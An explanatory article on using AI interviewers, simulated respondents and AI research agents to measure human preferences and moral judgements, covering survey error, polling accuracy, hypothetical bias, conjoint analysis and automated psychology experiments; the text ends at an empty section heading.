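# Learning human values from AI-run surveys, interviews and experiments

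## What is measured and which parts of a study an AI can run

An AI-run study is a study of people in which an AI system carries out at least one stage that a researcher or interviewer would otherwise do. The AI may ask the questions, sort the answers into categories, or design an experiment and recruit participants for it. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write code and follow written instructions. The largest interview projects now reach tens of thousands of people, which would be very expensive with human interviewers.

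Pollsters, market researchers and psychologists were asking people what they want and what they think is right long before AI systems ran studies, and they have spent decades measuring how misleading the answers can be. Most of their terms also apply to AI-run studies.

### Why AI developers want the answers

AI developers want systems that reliably do what people would wish, a task they call alignment, but nobody can write rules for it that cover every case. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, treated alignment as a learning problem. Developers would ask people many questions about which actions and outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to do well by that model's standard. Irving and Askell did not expect people to answer reliably and accurately, so the method could fail even if the machine learning worked. People answer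 quickly, from rules of thumb, and favour their own group. Many questions also need knowledge they lack, such as whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice. Wording matters too. Asking only "Do you prefer A or B?" may draw a worse answer than asking the same question with a relevant argument attached. Only experiments on people can show how large such effects are, which is why Irving and Askell asked social scientists for help.

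Much of the 2019 paper concerned debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Language models of the time could not argue well enough, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge. Language models have since become good enough to conduct interviews. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer because it knew from earlier research what people used Claude for but knew much less about how they felt about AI. Anthropic writes that the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

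### Preferences, moral judgements and values

The same shopper can buy the cheapest chicken in the supermarket, judge factory farming wrong and value kindness. A study could record any of these.

Her purchase shows a preference, which is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one item against another, whereas a word like "good" can apply to a single item. Her view of factory farming is a moral judgement, a verdict that an act, rule or outcome is right, wrong, better or worse. She can make that judgement without comparing products, and it extends to farms she will never buy from. Kindness is a value, a lasting standard she uses to make many choices and judgements, about how to treat a colleague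 as well as about chickens. A researcher cannot deduce one of these from another. Someone who values kindness may still refuse to pay more for chicken, and buying the chicken is not evidence that she approves of the farm.

Writing on AI often doesn't distinguish between the three. Irving and Askell used "human values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, corrected by reflection, and explicitly excluded general goals such as happiness or loyalty. A study that asks people which of two chatbot replies they like better therefore measures preferences, even if the word "values" is in its title.

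Researchers can learn people's preferences by asking about them (stated preferences) or by inferring them from choices (revealed preferences). The two can differ, as when a shopper tells an interviewer that she would pay more for free-range chicken and then buys the cheap pack. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. Choices also need interpretation. The shopper may have bought the cheap pack because she doesn't care about the animals, has a tight budget or misread the label. Irving and Askell gave the example of news feeds that developers train on clicks and likes, which can differ from what the same users would choose on reflection.

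Moral judgements are harder to check against behaviour. People can sincerely believe that factory farming is wrong and keep buying its products, so their purchases don't show that they think otherwise. Researchers therefore depend heavily on what people say.

People sometimes have no settled ranking. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, but a questionnaire that offers only those two choices will record a preference anyway. The same caution applies to moral dilemmas with two options, such as those of the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare. Answers to paired questions can also form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking fits.

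### The stages of a study

The first stage of a study is the question, such as what share of a country's adults judge factory farming wrong. Researchers then draw a sample, the people they will approach, and write an instrument, which may be a questionnaire, an interview guide or an experimental task. Next comes the interview or experiment. Coding then turns the answers into data, for instance by filing "it's cruel, but what can you do" under moral objections. The last stage is inference, the step from the people who answered to the whole population, or from the data to a theory.

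An AI can help at every stage of a study, but the risk varies by stage. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, ranks the uses of AI largely by how easily a researcher can inspect the output. An expert can read a draft questionnaire before anyone answers it, but it isn't feasible to read thousands of conversations that each took a different course. The report therefore rates the risk as manageable when AI helps write questions, high when it is used in data collection or analysis, and very high when it runs the whole workflow.

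### Three set-ups

An AI interviewer is a language model that asks a real person questions and chooses follow-ups based on the answers. It conducts the interview and often does some of the work before and after it. With Anthropic Interviewer, researchers define the study's questions and goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language. Afterwards, the tool groups the answers into themes and picks out quotations, and researchers check the results. According to Rothschild and colleagues, the risk grows with the interviewer's freedom. They rate it low if the system only switches between text and voice, moderate if it translates or paraphrases, and high if it writes new questions. Anthropic's tool is at the high end because it adjusts its follow-ups to each participant.

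Research on AI-run studies is new. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025), a review still in progress, covers 189 papers on language models in survey research, drawn from a literature search up to early 2025. Most of the empirical work dealt with writing questionnaires, simulating respondents and classifying text. Live interviewing and recruitment had received little attention.

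An AI research agent takes over far more of a study. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with nine components, which run from forming a hypothesis through designing the experiment, collecting data online and analysing them to formatting the manuscript. The system collected data from 288 people. The researchers gave it three tasks that psychologists had already validated, on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images.

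*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto-Psych. It picks the test items that best separate rival theories and launches the experiment on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid participants. It then analyses the answers, revises the theories and starts again. Here too, people chose the domain, supplied a template for the task and wrote the starting theories as computer programs. These choices would matter a great deal in a study of moral judgement, because whoever writes the template decides which judgements participants can express.

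*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a similar system, AutoCog, which takes four inputs from the researcher: the range of possible experiments, the range of possible models, two starting theories and a source of behaviour. The source can be people or a model built to reproduce human behaviour.

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey in place of a person, usually from a description such as "a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio with two children". A file of 2,000 simulated answers therefore records no person's opinion. Rothschild and colleagues insist that these cases are not "participants" and that researchers should not call the result a poll or a survey. They also avoid the term "synthetic sample" because the method involves no sampling. Simulated answers have modest uses, such as testing a questionnaire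 for faults before real people see it. Some researchers use them to fill gaps in human data, and some vendors sell them as a full replacement for it. When simulated answers replace human data entirely, the product is a forecast of what a survey would have found.

| Stage | AI interviewer | AI research agent | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researcher | AI, within a domain the researcher sets | Researcher |
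| Sample | Researcher | AI, through an online platform | None; at most descriptions of people |
| Instrument | Researcher, often from an AI draft | AI, from tasks or templates the researcher supplies | Researcher |
| Interview or experiment | AI asks, a person answers | AI runs it, a person responds | AI answers |
| Coding | AI, with checks by the researcher | AI | Researcher or AI |
| Inference | Researcher, with AI help | AI | Researcher |

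The table shows the usual division of labour; particular projects mix the columns.

### Reliability, validity and survey error

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what they intend it to measure. If the shopper says in both March and April that factory farming is wrong, the measurement looks reliable. But if she said so both times because the interviewer seemed to expect it, which survey researchers call a demand effect, the measurement is not valid. If her answer changes from month to month for no reason, the measurement is unreliable, and a single interview cannot show what she thinks.

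Rothschild and colleagues apply the terms reliability and validity to AI tools, asking, for example, whether a model gives the same substantive results when it repeats a task. An AI interviewer's reliability affects the validity of the study. If the model words its follow-ups differently for each person, respondents may understand the question differently, and their answers then no longer measure the same thing.

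Survey researchers classify survey errors using a framework called total survey error, for which *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010) is a standard reference. The framework separates errors of representation, which concern who answers, from errors of measurement, which concern what they say. *Comparative survey research*, a textbook chapter, follows Groves and Lyberg in listing the sources of each type. Errors of representation occur when the list from which researchers draw the sample leaves people out (coverage error), when chance makes the sample differ from the population (sampling error), or when people who decline differ from those who take part (nonresponse). Errors of measurement occur when a question doesn't capture the intended concept, when respondents or interviewers distort the answer, or when somebody codes it wrongly.

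An AI interviewer mostly affects measurement. It affects representation only to the extent that people are more or less willing to talk to a machine. Rothschild and colleagues point out that simulated respondents fall outside the framework because its builders designed it for human respondents.

Errors also differ in whether they average out. In *The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik has the reader imagine 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value. The variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average. Together they give the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

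mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula holds because the difference between each estimate and the truth equals the estimate's difference from the average estimate plus the average estimate's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over all repetitions gives the variance plus the squared bias. The cross-term is zero because the estimates' differences from their own average average to zero.

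Suppose 50% of adults think factory farming is wrong, but the interviewer's manner nudges some people into agreeing, so the survey gives 55% on average. The bias is 5 percentage points. With a simple random sample of n people, the variance of the estimate, in squared percentage points, is 55 × 45 / n.

| People interviewed | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Its square root, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
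| 100 | 25 | 24.75 | 49.75 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.48 | 27.48 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 0.02 | 25.02 | 5.0 |

The thousandfold increase in interviews nearly eliminates the variance but doesn't change the bias. An unbiased survey of just 100 people would have a variance of 50 × 50 / 100 = 25, making it as accurate as the biased survey of 100,000. The large survey would also look far more precise, with a conventional margin of error of about 0.3 points around the wrong number. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's largest project, so its size, almost 81,000 participants, is not evidence that its bias is small.

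Researchers can seldom calculate the full mean squared error of a real survey result, and University of Michigan guidelines on cross-cultural surveys note that researchers do not typically do so. The margin of error that pollsters publish usually covers only sampling variance. To compute the bias, researchers would need to know the true value from another source. An election provides that value for a poll of voting intentions, but there is no such count of the share of adults who judge factory farming wrong.

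## How accurate established surveys and market research are

Official statistics can test surveys in the same way that elections test polls, and purchases can test market research.

### Election polls

A pollster who interviews 800 people usually reports a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The figure comes from the formula for a simple random sample:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800) ≈ 0.035

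If the luck of the draw were the only source of error, 95% of such polls would land within that margin of the result.

Real polls do worse. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls, all from the last three weeks of a campaign, with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. The table gives the polls' root-mean-square error on the Republican share of the two-party vote.

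| Office | Error expected from sampling alone, in points | Actual error, in points | Share of 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% |
| President, by state | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

Across all offices, the polling error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Voters changing their minds late explains little of this error, since polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before.

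Much of the excess was bias shared by polls of the same election, about 2 points on average. The errors favoured neither party over the whole period, but pollsters tended to miss in the same direction within a single election, probably because they struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging ten polls of 800 people reduces the standard error from sampling to about 0.6 points but does not reduce the shared bias.

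Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* examined the gap between two candidates in 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025. The margin of error on this gap is twice the margin on one candidate's share, because a point that one candidate loses usually goes to the other. Even so, 23% of the polls missed by more than this wider margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Morris's rule of thumb is to double the reported margin. Kotak and Moore at Berkeley reached the same conclusion for polls taken a week before an election, according to Counts, writing for the University of California.

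Election polls don't seem to be getting less accurate. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, examined more than 30,000 national polls from 351 general elections and found that recent polling errors were not unusual.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reviews US polls after each presidential election. Its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) covers 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. The polling errors it reports are for the gap between the two parties' vote shares, so they need to be halved for comparison with errors on one party's share.

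| Year | Average error on the gap, in points | Average overstatement of the Democrats' position, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The 2024 polls were good by historical standards, and most choices of method made little difference to a poll's accuracy. The polls were much less consistent about groups within the electorate. Their estimates of how Hispanic Americans would vote varied widely and, on average, overstated support for Kamala Harris.

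In the 2026 midterms the polls erred the other way. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared final polling averages with the vote in 27 Senate and governor races. The polls had the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' lead. Democrats beat their polling average by at least 2 points in 23 of the races, and by about 4 points on average, according to Keeter's preliminary figures, summarised in the news report *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) put the average at 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. In the national House vote, polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead, but the party was on course to win by about 14.

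A few of these errors changed the predicted winner. In the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race, the polling average had the Republican ahead, but the Democrat won (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). Accuracy also varied considerably between pollsters. Across six close Senate races, average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*), although each pollster covered too few races to establish lasting skill.

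How far these numbers apply to a study of values depends on why the polls missed. Morris mostly blames the models pollsters use to predict which respondents will vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. His test would not detect whether Trump voters who had switched sides were also less willing to take surveys. Dimock (2026) says more generally, in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes, but that people predict their own behaviour badly and tend to report what they aspire to do.

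A survey on factory farming doesn't have to predict who will vote, which removes one source of error in election polls. But election pollsters can weight their samples so that respondents' recalled past votes match the last official result, which helps because most Americans vote for the same party in consecutive elections. According to AAPOR, a pollster who knew who would turn out in 2024 and how those people had voted in 2020 could have predicted the 2024 result almost perfectly. Researchers surveying moral opinions have no official record of past opinions to weight by.

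### Probability panels and opt-in samples

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Panel companies approximate this by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random and inviting the people they reach to take regular online surveys. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, usually through an advertisement, an app or a website that pays for completed surveys. Opt-in samples are far cheaper, and many AI-run studies use them.

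Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compares the accuracy of three probability panels and three opt-in samples. In June and July 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, aiming for 5,000 in each sample to limit random error. ItiChecked their answers against 28 benchmarks from official records and large government surveys, on matters such as smoking, employment and benefits. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Pew runs one of the probability panels, so it has a stake in the outcome, but even the least accurate probability panel, with an error of 3.0 points, did better than the most accurate opt-in sample, with 5.0.

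The averages hide large differences between questions. All six samples estimated the candidates' shares of the 2020 presidential vote well, but the opt-in samples among them overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average, and the share receiving Social Security by 15. Accuracy on an election is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on other questions. All three probability panels overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join survey panels are also more inclined to vote.

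Some of the errors in opt-in surveys come from people who answer without reading, or who say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for paid surveys. Suppose 8% of a sample always answers yes. If 1% of the honest respondents hold some view, the survey will report about 9% (0.92 × 1% + 8%). If 50% of them hold it, the survey will report 54%. Such respondents change the result little when opinion is evenly split, but they can make a rare view look common. This is a particular danger when a study asks whether people find something shocking acceptable.

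Pew later tested how common bogus respondents are. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 and included four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions. Removing that 18% cut the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions from 7% to 1%. Matching respondents to the voter register, a more expensive check, made that problem worse, because many honest people declined to give their names and some false respondents supplied details that matched.

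Opt-in survey companies sell to market researchers as well as pollsters, and clients can seldom check where the data came from. *Opt-in Online Research*, a conference talk by the pollster Gary Langer (2026), describes recent failures. In one, US prosecutors charged eight people with selling $10 million of fraudulent market survey data. In another, the Bible Society reported a rise in churchgoing among young Britons based on two YouGov surveys, and YouGov later discovered that it had failed to switch on some of its fraud checks.

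### Stated intentions and real purchases

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, and the answers help predict whether they will. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined meta-analyses covering 422 studies of all kinds of behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

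How well surveys predict purchases depends on the product and the question. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (2007) that intentions tracked purchases more closely for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for everyday ones, and over short periods than over long ones. Intentions also predicted purchases better when the question was about a particular brand rather than a whole category. So a survey can forecast next month's sales of a known car model fairly well but be a poor guide to sales of a product nobody has tried. Questions about future AI systems resemble questions about an untried product.

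These correlations may overstate how well surveys predict behavior. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, compared customers who had answered a survey about their intentions with similar customers who hadn't. They estimated that the link between intention and purchase was 58% stronger among the surveyed customers. Being asked seems to make people act more consistently with what they said, so a researcher who checks a survey only against its own respondents will overestimate its accuracy for people who weren't surveyed.

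A correlation also doesn't measure the level of demand. If 40% of shoppers say they will buy free-range chicken and 10% do, the intentions may correlate well with the purchases but overstate them fourfold. Economists measure this kind of error by asking some people what they would pay for an item, making others actually pay for it, and comparing the amounts. The difference is called hypothetical bias, and three meta-analyses give rather different estimates of it.

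List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found across 29 studies that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three, and by less for private goods than for public ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies, though a few very large ratios raised the mean. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies of consumer goods.

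For ordinary products, then, we can reasonably expect an error of about a fifth. The error may be considerably larger for public goods such as clean rivers or animal welfare, which are closer to what a study of values would ask about. Respondents can say they would pay for these goods without having to pay, and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, encourages them to say so.

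### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis infers how much each feature matters to people from their choices, instead of asking them directly. The researcher shows them pairs of options that differ on several features at once and asks them to choose one from each pair.

Suppose shoppers make many choices between two chickens. For each chicken, the researcher randomly sets whether it is indoor-reared or free-range and whether it costs £4 or £8. The table shows how often shoppers picked each type when it appeared.

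| | £4 | £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Free-range | 70% | 45% |
| Indoor-reared | 55% | 30% |

Shoppers picked free-range chickens (70 + 45) / 2 = 57.5% of the time and indoor-reared ones (55 + 30) / 2 = 42.5% of the time, so the effect of free-range rearing is 15 percentage points. By the same method, raising the price from £4 to £8 makes shoppers 25 points less likely to pick a chicken, or 6.25 points per pound if each extra pound has the same effect. Free-range rearing is then worth 15 / 6.25 = £2.40 to the average shopper.

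Statisticians call the 15 points an average marginal component effect. It combines how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they feel about it. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the effect can therefore be positive even when most people prefer the opposite, if the minority cares about the feature much more. The Moral Machine researchers used the same kind of effect to analyse answers from their website on driverless-car dilemmas.

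In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested the method against real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Before each vote, voters received a leaflet describing the applicant, with details such as country of origin and education, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic had affected the real votes. They then showed invented applicants with the same characteristics to a representative sample from the same population, using several survey designs. The most accurate design asked respondents to judge two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

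This result is impressive because people might hide their prejudices from a researcher on such a sensitive subject. However, it concerns the weight given to each characteristic, and a survey can estimate those weights correctly but misjudge how many applicants voters would accept overall. The conditions also favoured accuracy, because the real voters, like the respondents, based their decisions on a short written description.

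Conjoint analysis has a worse record with prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which include conjoint analysis, overstated what people would pay by more than direct questions did. This may be because survey respondents aren't spending real money and so give price too little weight. In the chicken example, suppose the extra £4 caused a drop of 35 points among real shoppers, compared with 25 in the survey. Free-range rearing would then be worth only 15 / 8.75 ≈ £1.70. The survey would have measured the appeal of free-range chicken correctly but overstated its money value by 40%.

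### Why moral judgements are harder to check

Surveys of moral judgements can't be checked against an election result or a sales figure. Referendums are the closest equivalent, but votes can also reflect other concerns. In September 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, but some of them may have thought the practice wrong and voted no because they feared higher food prices. Even a perfect count of people's moral judgements would show only what they believe is wrong, not whether they are right.

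Survey researchers often have no benchmark to check their results against because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, they usually run a survey when they don't know the answer. In most fields, somebody can occasionally obtain the true figure and learn how large the errors tend to be, but researchers studying moral judgements have to rely on indirect checks.

Researchers can measure how reliable answers are by asking the same question twice. Reliability limits what the answers can predict. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, if answers in March and April correlate at 0.49, their correlation with any behaviour can be at most 0.7. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, so experiments that repeat moral questions also vary the wording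 and the options.

Another check is to measure the same judgement by different methods, such as an anonymous questionnaire, a human interviewer and a conjoint task. Agreement is informative only if the methods have different weaknesses. Election polls that agree closely, for example, can all be wrong by the same few points. Two AI interviewers built on the same language model could likewise agree and both be wrong.

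Quality checks inside a survey also have limits. When Mercer removed the respondents who had failed the trap questions, the remaining answers looked more careful by all the usual measures, but the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote became slightly less accurate. The sample had too many Democratic voters, and the false respondents had partly offset this because they tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump. Mercer could detect the loss of accuracy because the election result was known, but a survey of moral opinion has no such result to check against, so the same clean-up would have looked like an improvement.

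Finally, researchers can test whether a stated judgement predicts what people do when they believe their choice has real consequences. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave participants a choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. People who only imagined the mouse dilemma were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it.

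The result is a reason not to treat answers to dilemmas as predictions of behaviour. It doesn't prove that the answers misreport people's moral judgements, since people don't always act on their judgements. Behaviour is better evidence of those judgements when the act requires little sacrifice and people have few other motives for it, as when someone who says that factory farming is wrong can sign a petition against it in private.

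## Experiments that AI agents designed and ran on people

Three AI research agents have each run a psychology experiment on people almost from start to finish. In a fourth study, a chatbot carried out a trial that researchers had designed. None of the four studies included questions about what is right or wrong.

### From hypothesis to manuscript

Wehr and colleagues built a system of more than 50 agents, which are language models with separate tasks. A master agent hands each stage of the study to another agent, which can create helpers and have reviewer agents check its output.

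Agents first brainstorm research questions, search academic databases to see whether anyone has already answered them, drop the impractical ones and rank the rest in a tournament. A method agent turns the winning question into an experimental protocol. It calculates how many participants the study needs and writes a preregistration, a record of the hypotheses and planned analyses made before data collection. An implementation agent then writes the code that sets up the study on Prolific, including the rules on who may take part.

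After participants finish, analysis agents clean the data and write the statistical code, about 7,700 lines per study. Another agent decides whether the evidence is strong enough or a follow-up experiment is needed. The remaining agents draw figures, write the manuscript, check that each reference exists and review the text much as journal referees would.

A study took about 17 hours of computing on average, not counting data collection. The language models cost about $114, and paying the participants cost about $4,500. An agent therefore saves researchers a lot of time but does little to make a large sample cheaper.

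The system wrote three manuscripts but ran only one experiment. Study 1 recruited 288 people, 277 of whom provided usable data, and Studies 2 and 3 tested different hypotheses on the same data. The system calculated that Study 3 needed 566 participants, about twice as many as it had.

The main findings were null. People with more precise visual memory were no better at mentally rotating shapes, and precision was negligibly related to broader spatial reasoning. People with vivid mental imagery were no more influenced by the previous item than other people were. In one study, only two of the five preregistered hypotheses received even partial support.

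Wehr and colleagues take these failed predictions as evidence that the system doesn't simply produce the results it expects. That is reasonable, but a study can also find nothing because its measures are too unreliable to detect a relationship. Study 1's manuscript included this as a possible explanation, since tasks that affect everybody similarly often distinguish poorly between individuals. Study 2's manuscript discussed reliability at length, but the study didn't measure it. The scientists who reviewed the manuscripts found the interpretations in Study 2's manuscript too confident.

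The reviewers praised the data screening and most of the statistics. They also found that participant numbers differed between sections of Study 2's manuscript, and that Study 3's manuscript stated a preregistered threshold of 70% but applied 65%. Some passages misrepresented existing theories. The system ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o3-mini, so a version using current models may well make fewer mistakes.

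Wehr and colleagues also had the system repeat Study 3 five times from the same research question. The analyses differed considerably, but all five runs reached the same broad conclusions. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because conceptual errors from the early stages tended to survive the later checks. A badly conceived question could therefore lead all five runs to the same wrong answer.

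The company Explore Science funded the work, owns the system and employs four of the seven authors. The manuscripts, data and analysis code are public, but the system's workflows are proprietary, so outsiders can check the results more easily than the process that produced them.

### How an agent chooses its questions

Auto-Psych, the system that Prystawski and colleagues built, also chooses the individual questions. It keeps a list of rival theories, each a computer program that predicts how people will answer any question of a particular type. It works in two loops, one inside the other.

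The outer loop designs and runs the experiments, and the inner loop improves the theories between them. The inner loop first fits every theory to all the answers so far. A critic agent then simulates answers from the best theory and looks for patterns that differ from those in the real answers. A theorist agent writes new theories to correct these failures, six at a time for up to five rounds. The best theories go back to the outer loop, which designs the next experiment to tell them apart.

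Auto-Psych chooses questions by their expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected information gain = H(M) − expected value of H(M | answer)

H(M) is the entropy of the theories, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one theory is certain and 1 when two theories are equally likely. H(M | answer) is the uncertainty that remains after an answer, and its expected value is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability.

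Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A predicts that a person will say yes to a question with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.1. If the person says yes, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A "no" answer favours theory B just as strongly, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both theories predict "yes" with probability 0.7, either answer leaves them equally likely and the gain is zero.

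| A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

This method's weakness is that it compares only the theories on the list. Suppose both theories predict that 70% of people will call some act wrong, but only 20% would. Asking people about the act would show that both theories are badly wrong, but the system has no reason to ask, because the expected gain is zero when both theories make the same prediction.

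It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Prystawski and colleagues cite simulations in which random experiments sometimes led to better estimates than experiments chosen to separate theories. But agent-designed experiments did better in tests of AutoCog, the similar system described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. AutoCog identified three simulated strategies in eight of nine runs when its agents designed the experiments, but only the most familiar of the three when the experiments were random. One way to hedge is to mix the methods. In a follow-up study, Prystawski and colleagues chose half the items for their information gain and half at random.

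### Did the agents find better theories?

In Auto-Psych's randomness study, participants saw two sequences of coin flips, such as HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH, and chose the one that looked more random. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either. The system carried out three separate runs of three experiments each, in which 359 people made 23,104 choices.

Each run started with four published theories and ended with one that predicted people's choices much better than any of them. In the best new theory, each person has an ideal rate of switching between heads and tails. A sequence looks less random to that person the further its switching rate is from the ideal, and also if it has a long streak or unequal numbers of heads and tails.

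The published theories were at some disadvantage. Prystawski and colleagues had to adapt them into a common programming framework, so they may not match the originals exactly. The winning theory is also far more flexible, with 17 parameters for the whole group and another six for each person, whereas the most complex published theory had seven and treated everyone alike. To see whether the extra complexity was necessary, the researchers removed one mechanism at a time. Removing the first few made little difference, but the predictions quickly got worse as more were removed.

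Auto-Psych also studied reference games, in which a participant works out which object a speaker means. If the objects are a blue square, a green square and a green circle, and the speaker says "green", most people choose the green square, because "circle" would have been the clearer word for the green circle. After experiments with 1,659 people, the researchers ran a preregistered follow-up with 1,108. Two of the three new theories significantly outperformed the best starting theory, which Auto-Psych had derived from older data. The follow-up was a stricter test than the randomness comparison, because its answers were not used to produce the theories.

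Prystawski and colleagues report two errors in the randomness study. A bug in the code that scored theories dropped six of the eight surviving theories before the second experiment of one run. A mistake in the experiment template also showed participants the pairs in order of information gain instead of random order, so any practice or tiredness always affected the same kind of pair. These errors probably don't explain the main result, since the two runs without the bug also beat the published theories by a wide margin. But a bug can do more damage in a closed loop than in a single experiment, because the theories that survive one round determine the questions in the next. A fixed order would be a more serious problem in a study of moral judgement, where one case can change how people see the next.

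AutoCog came closer to studying preferences, with a task that resembled shopping. Participants saw experts' ratings of two fictitious products, along with each expert's accuracy, and chose the product they thought was of higher quality rather than the one they liked more. There was a mathematically best way to combine the ratings, and at the end participants saw how well they had done by that standard.

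AutoCog completed two live runs, each with ten experiments of 25 people. In the second run it arrived at a theory of diminishing returns, in which an increase from 0 to 1 in an expert's rating counts for more than an increase from 4 to 5. The researchers tested the theory in a preregistered study with 150 people. When two products had advantages of equal size at different ends of the scale, participants chose the one with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, compared with the 50% that a theory without diminishing returns predicts. The theory also predicts that raising all the ratings by the same amount will weaken people's preference for the favoured product, but the evidence for this was weaker. The preference fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, a difference that passed the planned one-sided test but had a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

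### A trial of stated intentions

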